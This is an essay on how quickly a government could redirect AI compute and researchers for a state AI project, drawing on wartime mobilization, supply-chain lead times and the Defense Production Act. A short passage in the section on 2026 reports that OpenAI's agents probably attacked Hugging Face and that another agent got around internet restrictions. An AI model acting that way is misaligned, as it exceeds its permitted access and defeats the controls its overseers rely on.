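Operation Warp Speed copied several features of the wartime effort, including rival approaches, at-risk production and close government coordination. It was far narrower than OSRD, whose divisions covered subjects from radar and rockets to malaria and surgery. Gross and Sampat point out that no equivalent program existed for Covid-19 tests, treatments, contact tracing or safety in schools. No agency identified the most important questions, paid researchers to answer them and sorted good evidence from bad, and researchers crowded into some topics while neglecting others.

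The two efforts also spent money differently. OSRD mainly bought research and left its contractors free to change direction as they learned. Warp Speed relied much more on promises to buy finished doses. By the end of 2020 it had committed about $13 billion to vaccines. OSRD spent about $7.5 billion in 2020 dollars on all its work, excluding the Manhattan Project's plants.

Some of this difference comes from what already existed when each effort began. When Roosevelt created the NDRC in 1940, the federal government had almost no system for paying outside researchers. In fiscal year 2019, it spent more than $130 billion on research and development, about 50 times OSRD's peak annual budget, adjusted for inflation. Warp Speed could therefore concentrate on finishing and manufacturing vaccines, but the existing agencies had their own missions and procedures, and none had OSRD's role.

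Gross and Sampat note that the military told OSRD what it needed, while demand in the pandemic came from many different users. An agency like OSRD might have organized trials of treatments well, because hospitals could use the results directly. School safety would have been harder, because the agency would have struggled to learn what thousands of schools needed and could not have ordered most of them to follow its advice.

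### Are wartime programs good models?

Politicians and researchers have called for new Manhattan Projects or Apollo programs against cancer and climate change, and have cited the wartime model for AI. Mowery, Nelson and Martin argue in *Technology policy and global warming* that these are the wrong models for climate change. Their main objection is that the government developed the bomb and the Moon rocket and was their only customer, so it did not have to persuade anyone else to use them.

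Clean energy has to replace equipment that people already own, across many industries and countries. Early versions usually cost more and break down more often than what they replace, so buyers have good reason to wait. Improvements come from decades of use by many firms, and a central program cannot plan them. A technology can therefore work in the laboratory and still have little effect.

Mowery and colleagues also stress politics. US government spending on energy research rose after the oil crises of the 1970s and peaked at more than $10 billion around 1980, in 1992 dollars. By the mid-1980s it had fallen below $6 billion, as energy prices dropped and the sense of crisis faded. Private investors had little reason to trust a program that might end before they could sell anything. Apollo's spending also fell after 1966, but by then NASA had paid for most of the equipment it needed to reach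 the Moon.

They prefer three other American models. In agriculture, local advisers helped farmers use new research and reported problems back to researchers. In medicine, the government mainly funded basic science and training, and companies developed the drugs. In computing, the armed forces paid high prices for early machines and chips, and often made suppliers share production methods with a second firm. These examples are convincing evidence of how a technology spreads, but they took decades, so they offer little guidance to a government that needs a result within two years.

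Gross and Sampat agree that the Manhattan Project is a poor model for many problems and propose OSRD as a better one. OSRD worked on dozens of problems, chose them with the people who would use the results, and paid for rival approaches where the uncertainty and the stakes were highest. It concentrated radar research in one laboratory because the parts had to work together, but spread malaria research among many groups because they could test compounds separately. These principles can apply outside wartime, especially where one organization can say what it needs.

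OSRD's success makes it easy to overlook the drawbacks of its methods. Gross and Sampat describe Senator Harley Kilgore's objection that relying on elite universities and companies would exclude useful ideas and delay results. Bush later admitted that creating the NDRC had been an "end run" around the normal channels. Nobody knows whether a more open program would have been slower, since the government never tried one.

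Gross and Sampat also accept that OSRD's approach would be harder to use when customers are scattered, politics is divided and private firms have to carry out the solution, which is most of what Mowery, Nelson and Martin argue about climate change. The two groups therefore disagree less than their choice of historical models suggests. OSRD is a useful guide to developing a product quickly for a buyer who wants it, while Mowery and his colleagues are more persuasive about what happens when many buyers have to be convinced.

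A government can sometimes act as the missing customer by buying the first versions itself, as the American armed forces did with computers. Even then, commercial sales of computers and semiconductors did not start to grow until the late 1950s, more than a decade after federal investment in computing began.

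## How fast a state could redirect or build AI computing power

Private companies already own huge amounts of computing power that a government might want for an AI crash program. The government could take over their installed chips or pay for new ones. A takeover might take weeks, since nothing has to be manufactured. New chips also need memory, buildings and electricity, some of which now take years to get.

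AI companies use their chips to train models and to run them. Training means adjusting billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well, and the largest training runs use many thousands of closely linked chips for months. Companies then run copies of the finished model to answer customers or do research. The copies can run on separate machines in different cities, so this work is much easier to move to someone else's chips than training is.

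### Reassigning installed chips

Operators can switch a data centre to a new task by loading different software, whereas a car plant in 1941 had to wait six to twelve months for new machine tools. An AI model is a set of files, and copying a two-terabyte model over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second would take about 27 minutes. Shifting compute within one company should therefore take hours or days.

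Taking chips from several companies involves more work.

- The government needs access. A legal order can provide the authority, but the engineers who run each site also have to cooperate, because outsiders would not know how its networks and storage fit together.
- The software has to suit the chips. Google designs its own, and Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put them at about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024. Code written for Nvidia's chips needs changes and testing before it runs well on Google's.
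- A secret model needs protection. Commercial data centres serve many customers and employ people without security clearances.
- Existing customers lose service. Hospitals, banks and government offices may depend on the same machines, so somebody has to decide who can wait.

No government has tried this on a large scale. The times in the table are guesses based on the steps involved.

| Reassignment | Rough time | Slowest step |
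|---|---|---|
| From customers to research within one company | hours to days | stopping current work |
| Across companies, to run copies of a finished model | 2 to 8 weeks | access and displaced customers |
| Across companies, to train a model on different kinds of chips | 3 to 9 months | rewriting and testing software |
| To sites that can resist foreign spies | a year or more | rebuilding sites and vetting staff |

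The gain from pooling chips happens only once. In an estimate for the research organization Epoch AI, Berg and Ho calculate that merging American companies' resources would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. The biggest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so this is worth roughly one year of growth. The scenario *AI 2027* describes a smaller gain. In it, the American government can use the Defense Production Act to give weaker companies' data centres to the leading one, which raises that company's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent. This two-and-a-half-fold gain is worth about eight months at the same growth rate.

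Pooling might speed up AI research by less than either figure suggests. Many of the chips a government would seize are already training or running AI models, whereas the steel that went into tanks in 1942 had been going into cars. A merged laboratory would also end some of the companies' rival projects and might drop a method that would have worked.

### Lead times for new compute

The next table lists the main inputs for new compute. The entries for chips, memory and grid connections are general industry norms, so a buyer in late 2026 may have to wait longer.

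| Input | Approximate lead time | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips from an existing plant | several months, plus any queue | each chip goes through hundreds of processing steps |
| A new advanced chip plant | 3½ years | TSMC's first plant in Arizona, from ground-breaking in 2021 to volume production in late 2024 |
| High-bandwidth memory | months from existing lines, years from a new plant | three companies make nearly all of it |
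| Data centre | 4 to 16 months for a very fast project, 2 to 3 years for many large ones | xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over 4 months |
| Large grid connection | often several years | utilities may need new lines and substations |
| Large gas turbine | about 5 years | GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031 in July 2026 |

Colossus is a poor guide to ordinary construction times because xAI put it in a disused appliance factory. Berg and Ho note that 16 months for a similar project would normally be very impressive. Some of the largest sites take much longer. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Meta will start leasing a site in Texas in 2028 and one in Louisiana in 2029.

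Gas turbines have the longest wait in the table. They matter because a company that cannot get enough electricity from the grid can build its own power plant. GE Vernova's gas turbine backlog was 116 gigawatts in July (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By the autumn, GE Vernova expected to end the year with at least 130 gigawatts under contract, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*. It also expected its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025.

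A government could move to the front of this queue by giving its order a priority rating. If the July backlog fills GE Vernova's factories until early 2031, they must be making about 25 gigawatts a year. An order for 7.4 gigawatts, the amount Berg and Ho think a national project would need, would take up three or four months of output. This would delay turbines for other buyers, most of whom are not data-centre operators. As with the wartime A-1 rating, a priority rating works only while few orders have one.

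The limiting factor for a company is probably data-centre space with enough electricity, while for a state it would probably be advanced chips and their memory. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, although that capacity may include chips as well as buildings. A government with emergency powers could take electricity from other users, but it could not order a factory in Taiwan to serve it first.

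A government that wants a reserve of computing power would do better to keep empty data centres with power already connected than to stockpile chips. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years and its data centres to last between seven and 40 years. Chips also become outdated quickly. If the compute that a dollar buys grows by 30 percent a year, as Berg and Ho assume, the same money buys more than twice as much after three years.

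### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that the United States could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027 if it treated AI like the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They assumed that the government would start the project, merge private AI resources and have strong political support. The run would use about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 500 times that of the largest run they knew of. An earlier Epoch report had examined whether training runs could reach that scale by 2030, so a national project would save at least two years.

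The first of two compute estimates starts with spending. Apollo's peak share of national output, about 0.8 percent, would be $244 billion a year in 2025. The estimate assumes that the project spends this much each year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware. At the start, each dollar of hardware buys 22 billion operations per second, and this improves by 30 percent a year. The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips achieve 40 percent of their theoretical speed, and a less precise number format doubles that speed.

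0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10^9 × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29

The second method extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to the United States. It gives the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 AI chips and about 3 × 10^29 operations. The two methods share several assumptions, so their rough agreement supports the result only to a limited degree.

Berg and Ho calculated that a single site with all those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7 gigawatts. They considered one site because it is the hardest case for electricity. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, but Berg and Ho thought a government could avoid much of this wait. American companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the project could claim most of it. It could also expand planned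 sites in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, and requisition electricity from nearby plants. They concluded that chips would limit the project before power did.

The power estimate is probably too low. It assumes that chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year and multiplies their power use by 0.4 because they reach only 40 percent of their theoretical speed. But a chip can draw most of its rated power at that speed, since moving data also takes energy. At full rated power, the same cluster would need 18.5 gigawatts, more than twice the new gas capacity planned for 2027. The project could still spread the chips over several sites, but training one model across distant sites is harder.

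Berg and Ho give other reasons for caution. A war over Taiwan could cut off the chips when the government most wanted them, and large purchases would raise prices. Engineers also need smaller runs to find out what goes wrong before they attempt one hundreds of times larger than the last. These tests have to happen one after another, so more chips would only partly shorten the process. The Hanford pile's unexpected shutdown in 1944 was a scaling problem of this kind.

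### What has happened since July 2025

Private companies have already exceeded the spending Berg and Ho imagined for the government. Fitzgerald puts the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, which as a share of national output is about three times Apollo's peak. The plans totaled at least $640 billion in January, and he thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

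Some of that money is spent on other things or on sites abroad. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and much of the rest went to warehouses and delivery. Google spent about 65 percent of its technical investment on servers and networking equipment. If Amazon's cloud share holds all year and the other companies divide their money as Google does, the four will spend roughly $420 billion on servers and networking equipment in 2026. That is still more than twice the $195 billion a year that Berg and Ho allowed for hardware.

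If a government spent Apollo's peak share today, it would therefore add only about a third to what four companies already spend. The United States has not merged the companies' compute, so the other half of the estimate remains untested. A project that started in November 2026 would have 14 months to meet the 2027 date. That is too little time to get a newly ordered turbine or chip plant without taking someone else's, so nearly all its gain would have to come from pooling existing chips and redirecting orders.

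### Slack and foreign suppliers

AI suppliers have much less room to expand quickly than American industry had in 1940. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70 percent in a year to $62 billion. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to sell $85 billion in securities, and Meta plans to sell $95 billion.

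A government can borrow more easily than private companies can, but it would be bidding for many of the same products. By the end of September, Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Some of the extra public money would go to higher prices until suppliers built new factories. It would help sooner if private investors lost confidence and cancelled orders, because the government could then take over equipment already on the way.

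The chip supply also depends on other countries. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that American AI companies use, and most of its leading factories are in Taiwan. Two of the three main memory makers are South Korean. An American priority rating does not directly bind these companies' plants in Taiwan and South Korea.

The closest wartime parallel is rubber. In early 1942 Japan captured most of the areas that supplied the United States with rubber, and the government had to create a synthetic rubber industry. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that building the industry from almost nothing took four years, despite massive government funding. Chip plants might take longer to replace than rubber plants, because they depend on specialized machines from a few foreign suppliers. But the United States already has some advanced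 chip plants, and chips already installed would keep working after a blockade began.

### Forecasts based on wartime conversion

Several forecasts use the Second World War to estimate how fast advanced AI could convert existing factories to make robots. The robots could then build more factories, including ones for chips and power equipment. No ordinary factory could switch directly to advanced chips, which require extremely clean rooms and nanometre precision.

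*AI 2027* explicitly models its robot buildup on wartime factory conversion. In February 2028 of its story, the leading AI company starts buying 10 percent of American car factories and converting them to make 100,000 robots a month. The story projects a million robots of various kinds a month by mid-year. An appendix assumes that conversion would go about five times faster than it did in the war because a million superintelligent AIs would manage it. The scenario acknowledges that this is faster than any historical conversion and calls the figure a guess.

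How long a fivefold speed-up would take depends on the start and end dates used for the original. American munitions output took 41 months to go from funded start to peak, and a fifth of that is about eight months. It reached half the peak in 25 months, a fifth of which is five months. Measuring from Pearl Harbor to half the peak gives only six weeks after the same speed-up. The scenario's schedule of about four or five months fits the 25-month measure best, but only if the AI company starts with as much preparation as the country had in June 1940.

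AI managers could have prevented some of the wartime delays, such as those caused by design changes, hoarded tools and missing parts. Better planning would have done less to speed up pouring concrete or cutting metal.

Suppose a conversion takes 24 months, half of it planning and coordination and half physical work. If AI makes the planning and coordination ten times faster and the physical work one and a half times faster, the conversion takes 9.2 months, which is 2.6 times as fast. To make the whole conversion five times as fast, AI would also have to make the physical work more than three times faster. The wartime record cannot show whether that is possible, because no factory then had AI to manage or do the work.

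In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd takes only one fact from the war, that car companies switched to planes and tanks "in a matter of years". He bases the rest of his estimate on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at 1,500 kilograms each. If car factories put half that total weight into 80-kilogram robots instead, they would reach roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. He asks people who know manufacturing to check the estimate.

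Weight is a poor measure of what a factory can make. American car plants had plenty of floor space and tools in 1941, but most of their owners' defence work still needed new buildings. Robots also need different parts. Denain and Rivière find that the world's supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that give a robot's joints their strength, would supply only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. Todd's billion robots would require 2,000 times as many reducers, unless engineers found a design that needed fewer.

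In an online discussion of Todd's post *How quickly could robots scale up*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made a similar estimate for a world without superintelligence. After a brief search, he thought wartime aircraft output had perhaps grown tenfold in the first year or two and then doubled each year. From this he suggested that robot production could rise from 10,000 to a billion a year in five years, which requires tenfold growth every year. Even two years of tenfold growth followed by three years of doubling would bring production to only 8 million a year. Todd replied that the wartime programs had not quite sustained tenfold annual growth for five years.

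The table shows how large the difference is by applying each of Denain and Rivière's wartime growth rates for five years to an initial output of 10,000 robots.

| Case | Growth per year | Robots per year after five years |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes | 2.8 times | 1.7 million |
| American tanks | 4.5 times | 18 million |
| American synthetic rubber | 4.65 times | 22 million |
| Kokotajlo's estimate | 10 times | 1 billion |

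Even the first three rows are optimistic, since American munitions output as a whole stopped growing in less than four years.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, relies less on the wartime comparison. It estimates, mainly by comparing what factories produce with what they cost to build, that the number of robots could at first double in about a year. American manufacturing each year adds value equal to about half that of its buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years. The paper shortens this because AI would manage the factories better. For the switch from existing products to robots, it refers readers to Todd's post. Its long-term forecast could therefore be right even if the wartime comparison is wrong, but it adds no new evidence about how fast the initial conversion would be.

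Denain and Rivière estimate more carefully that refitting an American car plant would take 6 to 10 months and building a new factory in most Western countries would take two years or more. If demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume that human managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build other robots, so their numbers are reasonable for ordinary industry but probably too low for the world that *AI 2027* describes.

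They also compare growth before and after sudden increases in demand. In the cases they consider most comparable, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter production, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the increase in demand and 2.8-fold a year after it. The range depends on which cases count as comparable, since it leaves out synthetic rubber, which went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold growth a year.

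The four companies spent 84 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If a wartime AI mobilization multiplied that 1.84-fold growth by the same factor of 1.4 to 2.2, their spending would reach roughly $1.9–3 trillion in 2027, or 6 to 10 percent of American national output. The United States spent a much larger share on the Second World War, so a determined government could find the money, but it would have to spend most of it before any chip plant begun in 2026 could open.

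## How fast a state could redirect AI researchers, and whether that is fast enough

A government with enough chips would still need people who know how to train AI models. The best AI researchers, like the physicists of 1940, are few and already have jobs. Universities employed most of the physicists and were willing to lend them, but the companies that employ the leading AI researchers want to keep them.

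### AI researchers and the physicists of 1940

The American Physical Society had roughly 4,000 members in 1940. The American companies that train the most capable AI models employ well over 10,000 people, but many of those employees sell the models, maintain them or build products around them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a government project would need a core team of a few hundred researchers. If he is right, recruiters could identify most of them by name, as the Radiation Laboratory's founders did with physicists in the autumn of 1940.

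Pay is a larger obstacle than it was in World War II. OSRD's contractors generally paid scientists about what they had earned in peacetime. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million, while the ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. The government could avoid the federal limit by paying the companies for research, as the NDRC paid universities. The researchers would then keep their jobs, salaries and shares.

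A government that hired AI researchers by contract would still face the problem that non-citizens cannot normally get a full security clearance. Among the most highly rated authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 who worked at American institutions, about 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Some of the foreign graduates have since become American citizens, but even for citizens, a top-secret clearance took roughly eight months in 2025. A government in a hurry could grant temporary access or make exceptions, as Groves did for Oppenheimer. Otherwise it would have to leave out a large share of the best people, as Bush did when he barred foreign-born scientists from the uranium committee.

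Physicists in 1940 were also unusually willing to help. Most of the leading ones joined OSRD's work before the United States entered the war, without being drafted. AI researchers are more divided about military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a protest against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google did not renew it. But in 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time reserve officers, including one each from Meta and OpenAI. A war or an obvious threat would probably make more researchers willing to help, but a peacetime order might make them less willing.

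The US Tech Force, the government's main recruiting scheme for technologists, is meant to improve the software and data systems of federal agencies. The federal personnel office announced it in December 2025 and planned to hire about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. The scheme could help the government use AI, but it is not aimed at AI researchers and would not give the government a team able to train a leading model.

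### What the companies did in 2026

AI companies can stop work quickly. OpenAI found on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It acted faster after another agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September, pausing most other training and testing of its most capable models by 25 September.

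AI companies can also reassign people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Like OpenAI's pauses, this took days or weeks, while a government would need months to hire the same people.

These examples are weak evidence of how quickly a state could do the same. The engineers kept their employer, pay and colleagues, and could start on code they already knew. They needed no new clearance, and their managers had chosen the work. The number of people moved is also a poor measure of the result, because an engineer can change teams in a day but take months to become useful in the new one.

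OpenAI's pauses are even weaker evidence, because stopping work is easier than starting it, as it was for the car makers in 1942. A company can halt a training run without finding anything to replace it.

The next table gives rough guesses for different ways of redirecting AI research, counted from the order to the start of useful work.

| Change | Rough time | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|
| A company stops a training run | days | deciding to stop |
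| A company moves staff to related work | 2 to 8 weeks | learning the new task |
| A willing company does research for the government | 1 to 4 months | contract and access to secret data |
| Several hundred researchers from rival companies join a secure project | 6 to 18 months | clearances, agreement between companies, a secure site |
| Universities train new researchers | 5 years or more | graduate study |

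The fourth row has the widest range because it depends most on politics. In a war, a president might accept temporary clearances and the companies might agree at once. In peacetime, either step could take longer than the upper end of the range.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind the vaccine program's priority ratings, against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to comply. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut ties, or invoke the act to make it adapt its model to the military's needs. A senior Pentagon official told reporters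 that the act would let the military use Anthropic's tools "if they want to or not", according to Michigan Public (2026).

It is not clear how far the Defense Production Act would let the president redirect AI researchers. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three powers in Title I of the act. The president can assign priority ratings to contracts, which agencies do routinely, and can require a capable company to accept a contract. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he considers necessary, but presidents have hardly used this power since the Korean War.

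The first three rows of the table follow Rozenshtein's analysis.

| Demand | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Answer the government's requests to an existing model first | well established |
| Supply the existing model without the company's limits on use | disputed, but the wording on allocation arguably favours the government |
| Retrain the model to remove its safeguards | weaker, because the result looks like a new product |
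| Make researchers join a government project | no clear basis |

The legal basis for the second demand depends on what counts as the product. The government could argue that Claude without usage limits is the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sells no such service to anyone. The regulations let a company refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude might also violate the First Amendment if it compelled the company to express values it rejects.

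An order to do new AI research would probably fall between the second and third demands. The companies already do such research, but mostly for themselves. The government could point to the act's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology. On the other side, Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who argues that if Congress wanted companies to accept contracts for things they do not normally supply, it should have said so clearly.

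Even a valid order would bind the company but not its staff, who could resign. The government also could not use the act to cap their pay or take over the laboratory. The original law included powers to requisition property, set wage ceilings and settle labour disputes, but Congress let them expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

The act's voluntary provisions may be more useful for research. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes powers to make voluntary agreements with industry and to keep a pool of executives who volunteer to be called into government. Companies that cooperate under such an agreement get some protection from antitrust suits, which Merck feared during the penicillin program.

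The threat did not produce a quick result. *The State of the AI Market in Wartime*, an investor commentary by Heffernan (2026), reports that Anthropic was contesting a supply-chain risk designation in court in late October, eight months later, so the Pentagon had evidently carried out the other half of Hegseth's ultimatum. Rozenshtein had warned that the government might not need to win in court if the threat changed a company's behaviour, and other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Pressure therefore seems to work faster on companies that are willing to deal than on one that is prepared to sue.

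In November 2026, after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, Pentagon leaders wanted the board to bring him back, and officials reportedly considered using the act as leverage again. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, which relays a Washington Post report, quotes an unnamed official saying the act could force Nvidia to shift production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump lobbied the board directly and that it reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. A president can evidently influence one appointment at an AI company in less than two weeks without a formal order, but Huang wanted his job back, so nobody had to work against their will.

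### Is the act in force?

In early December 2026 the Defense Production Act was in force, but most of it was due to expire on 11 December under a stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 2 September. An August draft of that law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), extends the act from 30 September to 11 December. The final law seems to have kept this extension, since Trump invoked the act on 22 October to offer financial support to the oil industry (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*).

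Congress had let the act lapse as recently as October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new contracts with priority ratings, although Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* argues that they may still be able to place rated orders under some existing contracts. A short lapse would therefore do little harm to a shell supplier that already has a rated contract, but it could delay a first order to an AI company.

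A longer renewal might come with new limits. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 but allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. This would be a modest obstacle, because the president can declare a national emergency himself. Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, may want something stricter. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the act this way would destroy its bipartisan support (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)).

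### The American government's position in December 2026

The American government had no project of its own to build advanced AI and supervised the companies building it mostly by agreement. At the end of September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 3 December officials met the signatories, which include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments gives the government researchers or computing power.

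Trump created a coordinating office, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it is not a research laboratory. In 1940, the NDRC took about as long to go from its first meeting to opening the Radiation Laboratory. The comparison is a little unfair because Vannevar Bush was working during a war in Europe and had a clear list of military needs, but it shows how far the new office is from a crash program.

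The government has also begun to control the models themselves. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes an unpublished framework that works as a licensing system in practice, and the Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate enforcement. Both give officials more contact with the companies, which could save a few weeks if the government later wanted their researchers. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher 2026) argues that Washington should go further and treat the companies' security as a national responsibility. Secure sites and vetted staff are among the slowest parts of a state project, so preparing them early would shorten the lead time of any later project.

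### Setting lead times against AI's pace

One way to judge whether a mobilization is fast enough is to ask how much AI would improve while it was under way. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Several estimates from 2026 put the doubling time at about four months. If that continues, the growth during a lead time is:

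growth = 2^(lead time in months ÷ 4)

The table starts from a time horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, and assumes a 40-hour week.

| Lead time | Historical example | Doublings | Growth | Time horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Operation Warp Speed, launch to first authorized vaccine | 1.75 | 3.4-fold | 54 hours, just over a week |
| 18 months | American ammunition plants, funding to one of each essential type running | 4.5 | 23-fold | 362 hours, about 9 weeks |
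| 36 months | a typical Second World War program, funding to scale | 9 | 512-fold | 8,192 hours, about 4 years |

On these figures, if AI could do two days' work when a government began an 18-month program, it could do two months' work by the time the program ended. The planners of a three-year program could hardly predict what AI would be able to do by the end of it.

The result depends heavily on how quickly AI's time horizon doubles. METR's measurements from 2019 to 2025 gave a doubling time of about seven months, and at that rate the horizon grows only 6-fold in 18 months and 35-fold in 36. If it doubles every three months, it grows 64-fold in 18 months. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so every figure in the table's last column is beyond what anyone can measure well.

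A 23-fold increase in time horizon also does not mean that AI does 23 times as much valuable work. A model that completes half of its two-month tasks fails the other half, and somebody has to check which ones. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where a computer can often check the answer, but work in other fields may be harder to check.

The comparison also applies only to the things a state builds that lose value as AI improves. A program to adapt one particular model for the military could finish with an obsolete product, much as Chrysler began work on a tank that the Army then abandoned. Eighteen months is far too long for such a program, but it may be acceptable for a data centre with power, a security-cleared research team or a tested legal agreement, which can serve next year's model as well as this year's.

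Finally, a state project would itself affect the pace of AI, because it would take researchers and chips that the companies depend on. Moving them to a secure site would probably slow the leading companies for a few months, so AI's time horizon would grow less than the formula predicts. Foreign rivals, however, would not slow down.

### Will there be a state project?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would start some form of project to build superhuman AI. He argued that officials would not leave such a powerful weapon to start-ups once they saw what it could do, and that only a government could protect it from foreign spies. The secrets include both the trained models and the methods researchers know, so the researchers would have to join the project. He did not think this required formal nationalization, because the companies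 could work with the state much as defence contractors do.

Official support for the idea grew after he wrote. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* reports that a congressional commission on China recommended a program modelled on the Manhattan Project in November 2024, and that the energy secretary made a similar call in July 2025. The paper, by an Army general and a policy researcher, embraces the name but proposes something quite different from Los Alamos. It argues that AI advances mainly by refining known methods and getting more chips, which takes a large network of companies more than a secluded group of scientists. Under its proposal, the Army would help build and guard the infrastructure.

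The government may not start a crash program, because companies are already doing the work that such a program would pay for. It can buy access to their models, inspect them and control their release without running the research. The steps it took in the autumn of 2026 all fit this approach. The lack of a crash program so far is weaker evidence, because Roosevelt did not approve full-scale atomic plants until more than three years after Einstein's letter.

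The two sides differ most on how much warning the government will get. If AI first alarms officials by replacing large numbers of office workers, and AI that can do AI research on its own is still three years away, even a slow project could gather the researchers in time. But if the system that alarms them can already do that research, rival companies may be only months behind, and a project that needs 18 months would start too late to control the technology. Officials could therefore want what Aschenbrenner predicts and still not have time to do it.

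### Could AI shorten the lead times?

A common reply is that historical lead times no longer apply, because AI could do much of the research. If so, a government might not need to move many researchers. It could run more copies of a model on chips it had already taken over, which might take weeks. It would still need people to choose the problems and notice when the results are wrong, but perhaps dozens instead of hundreds.

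AI would shorten some steps much more than others. Suppose that an 18-month project consists of six months of law and politics, six months of recruiting and vetting, and six months of technical work, one after another. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster and the recruiting twice as fast, and leaves the politics unchanged, the project takes:

6 + 3 + 0.6 = 9.6 months

If AI time horizons still doubled every four months, they would grow about 5-fold during the project instead of 23-fold, which would be a large gain for the government.

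But AI that speeds up the government's technical work would presumably speed up the companies' research too. If the doubling time fell to two months, the 9.6 months would span 4.8 doublings, or about 28-fold growth. The government would be slightly further behind than before, despite having nearly halved its lead time. In this example, almost two-thirds of the remaining time goes to legal and political questions, which a government can begin to settle before it needs the researchers.
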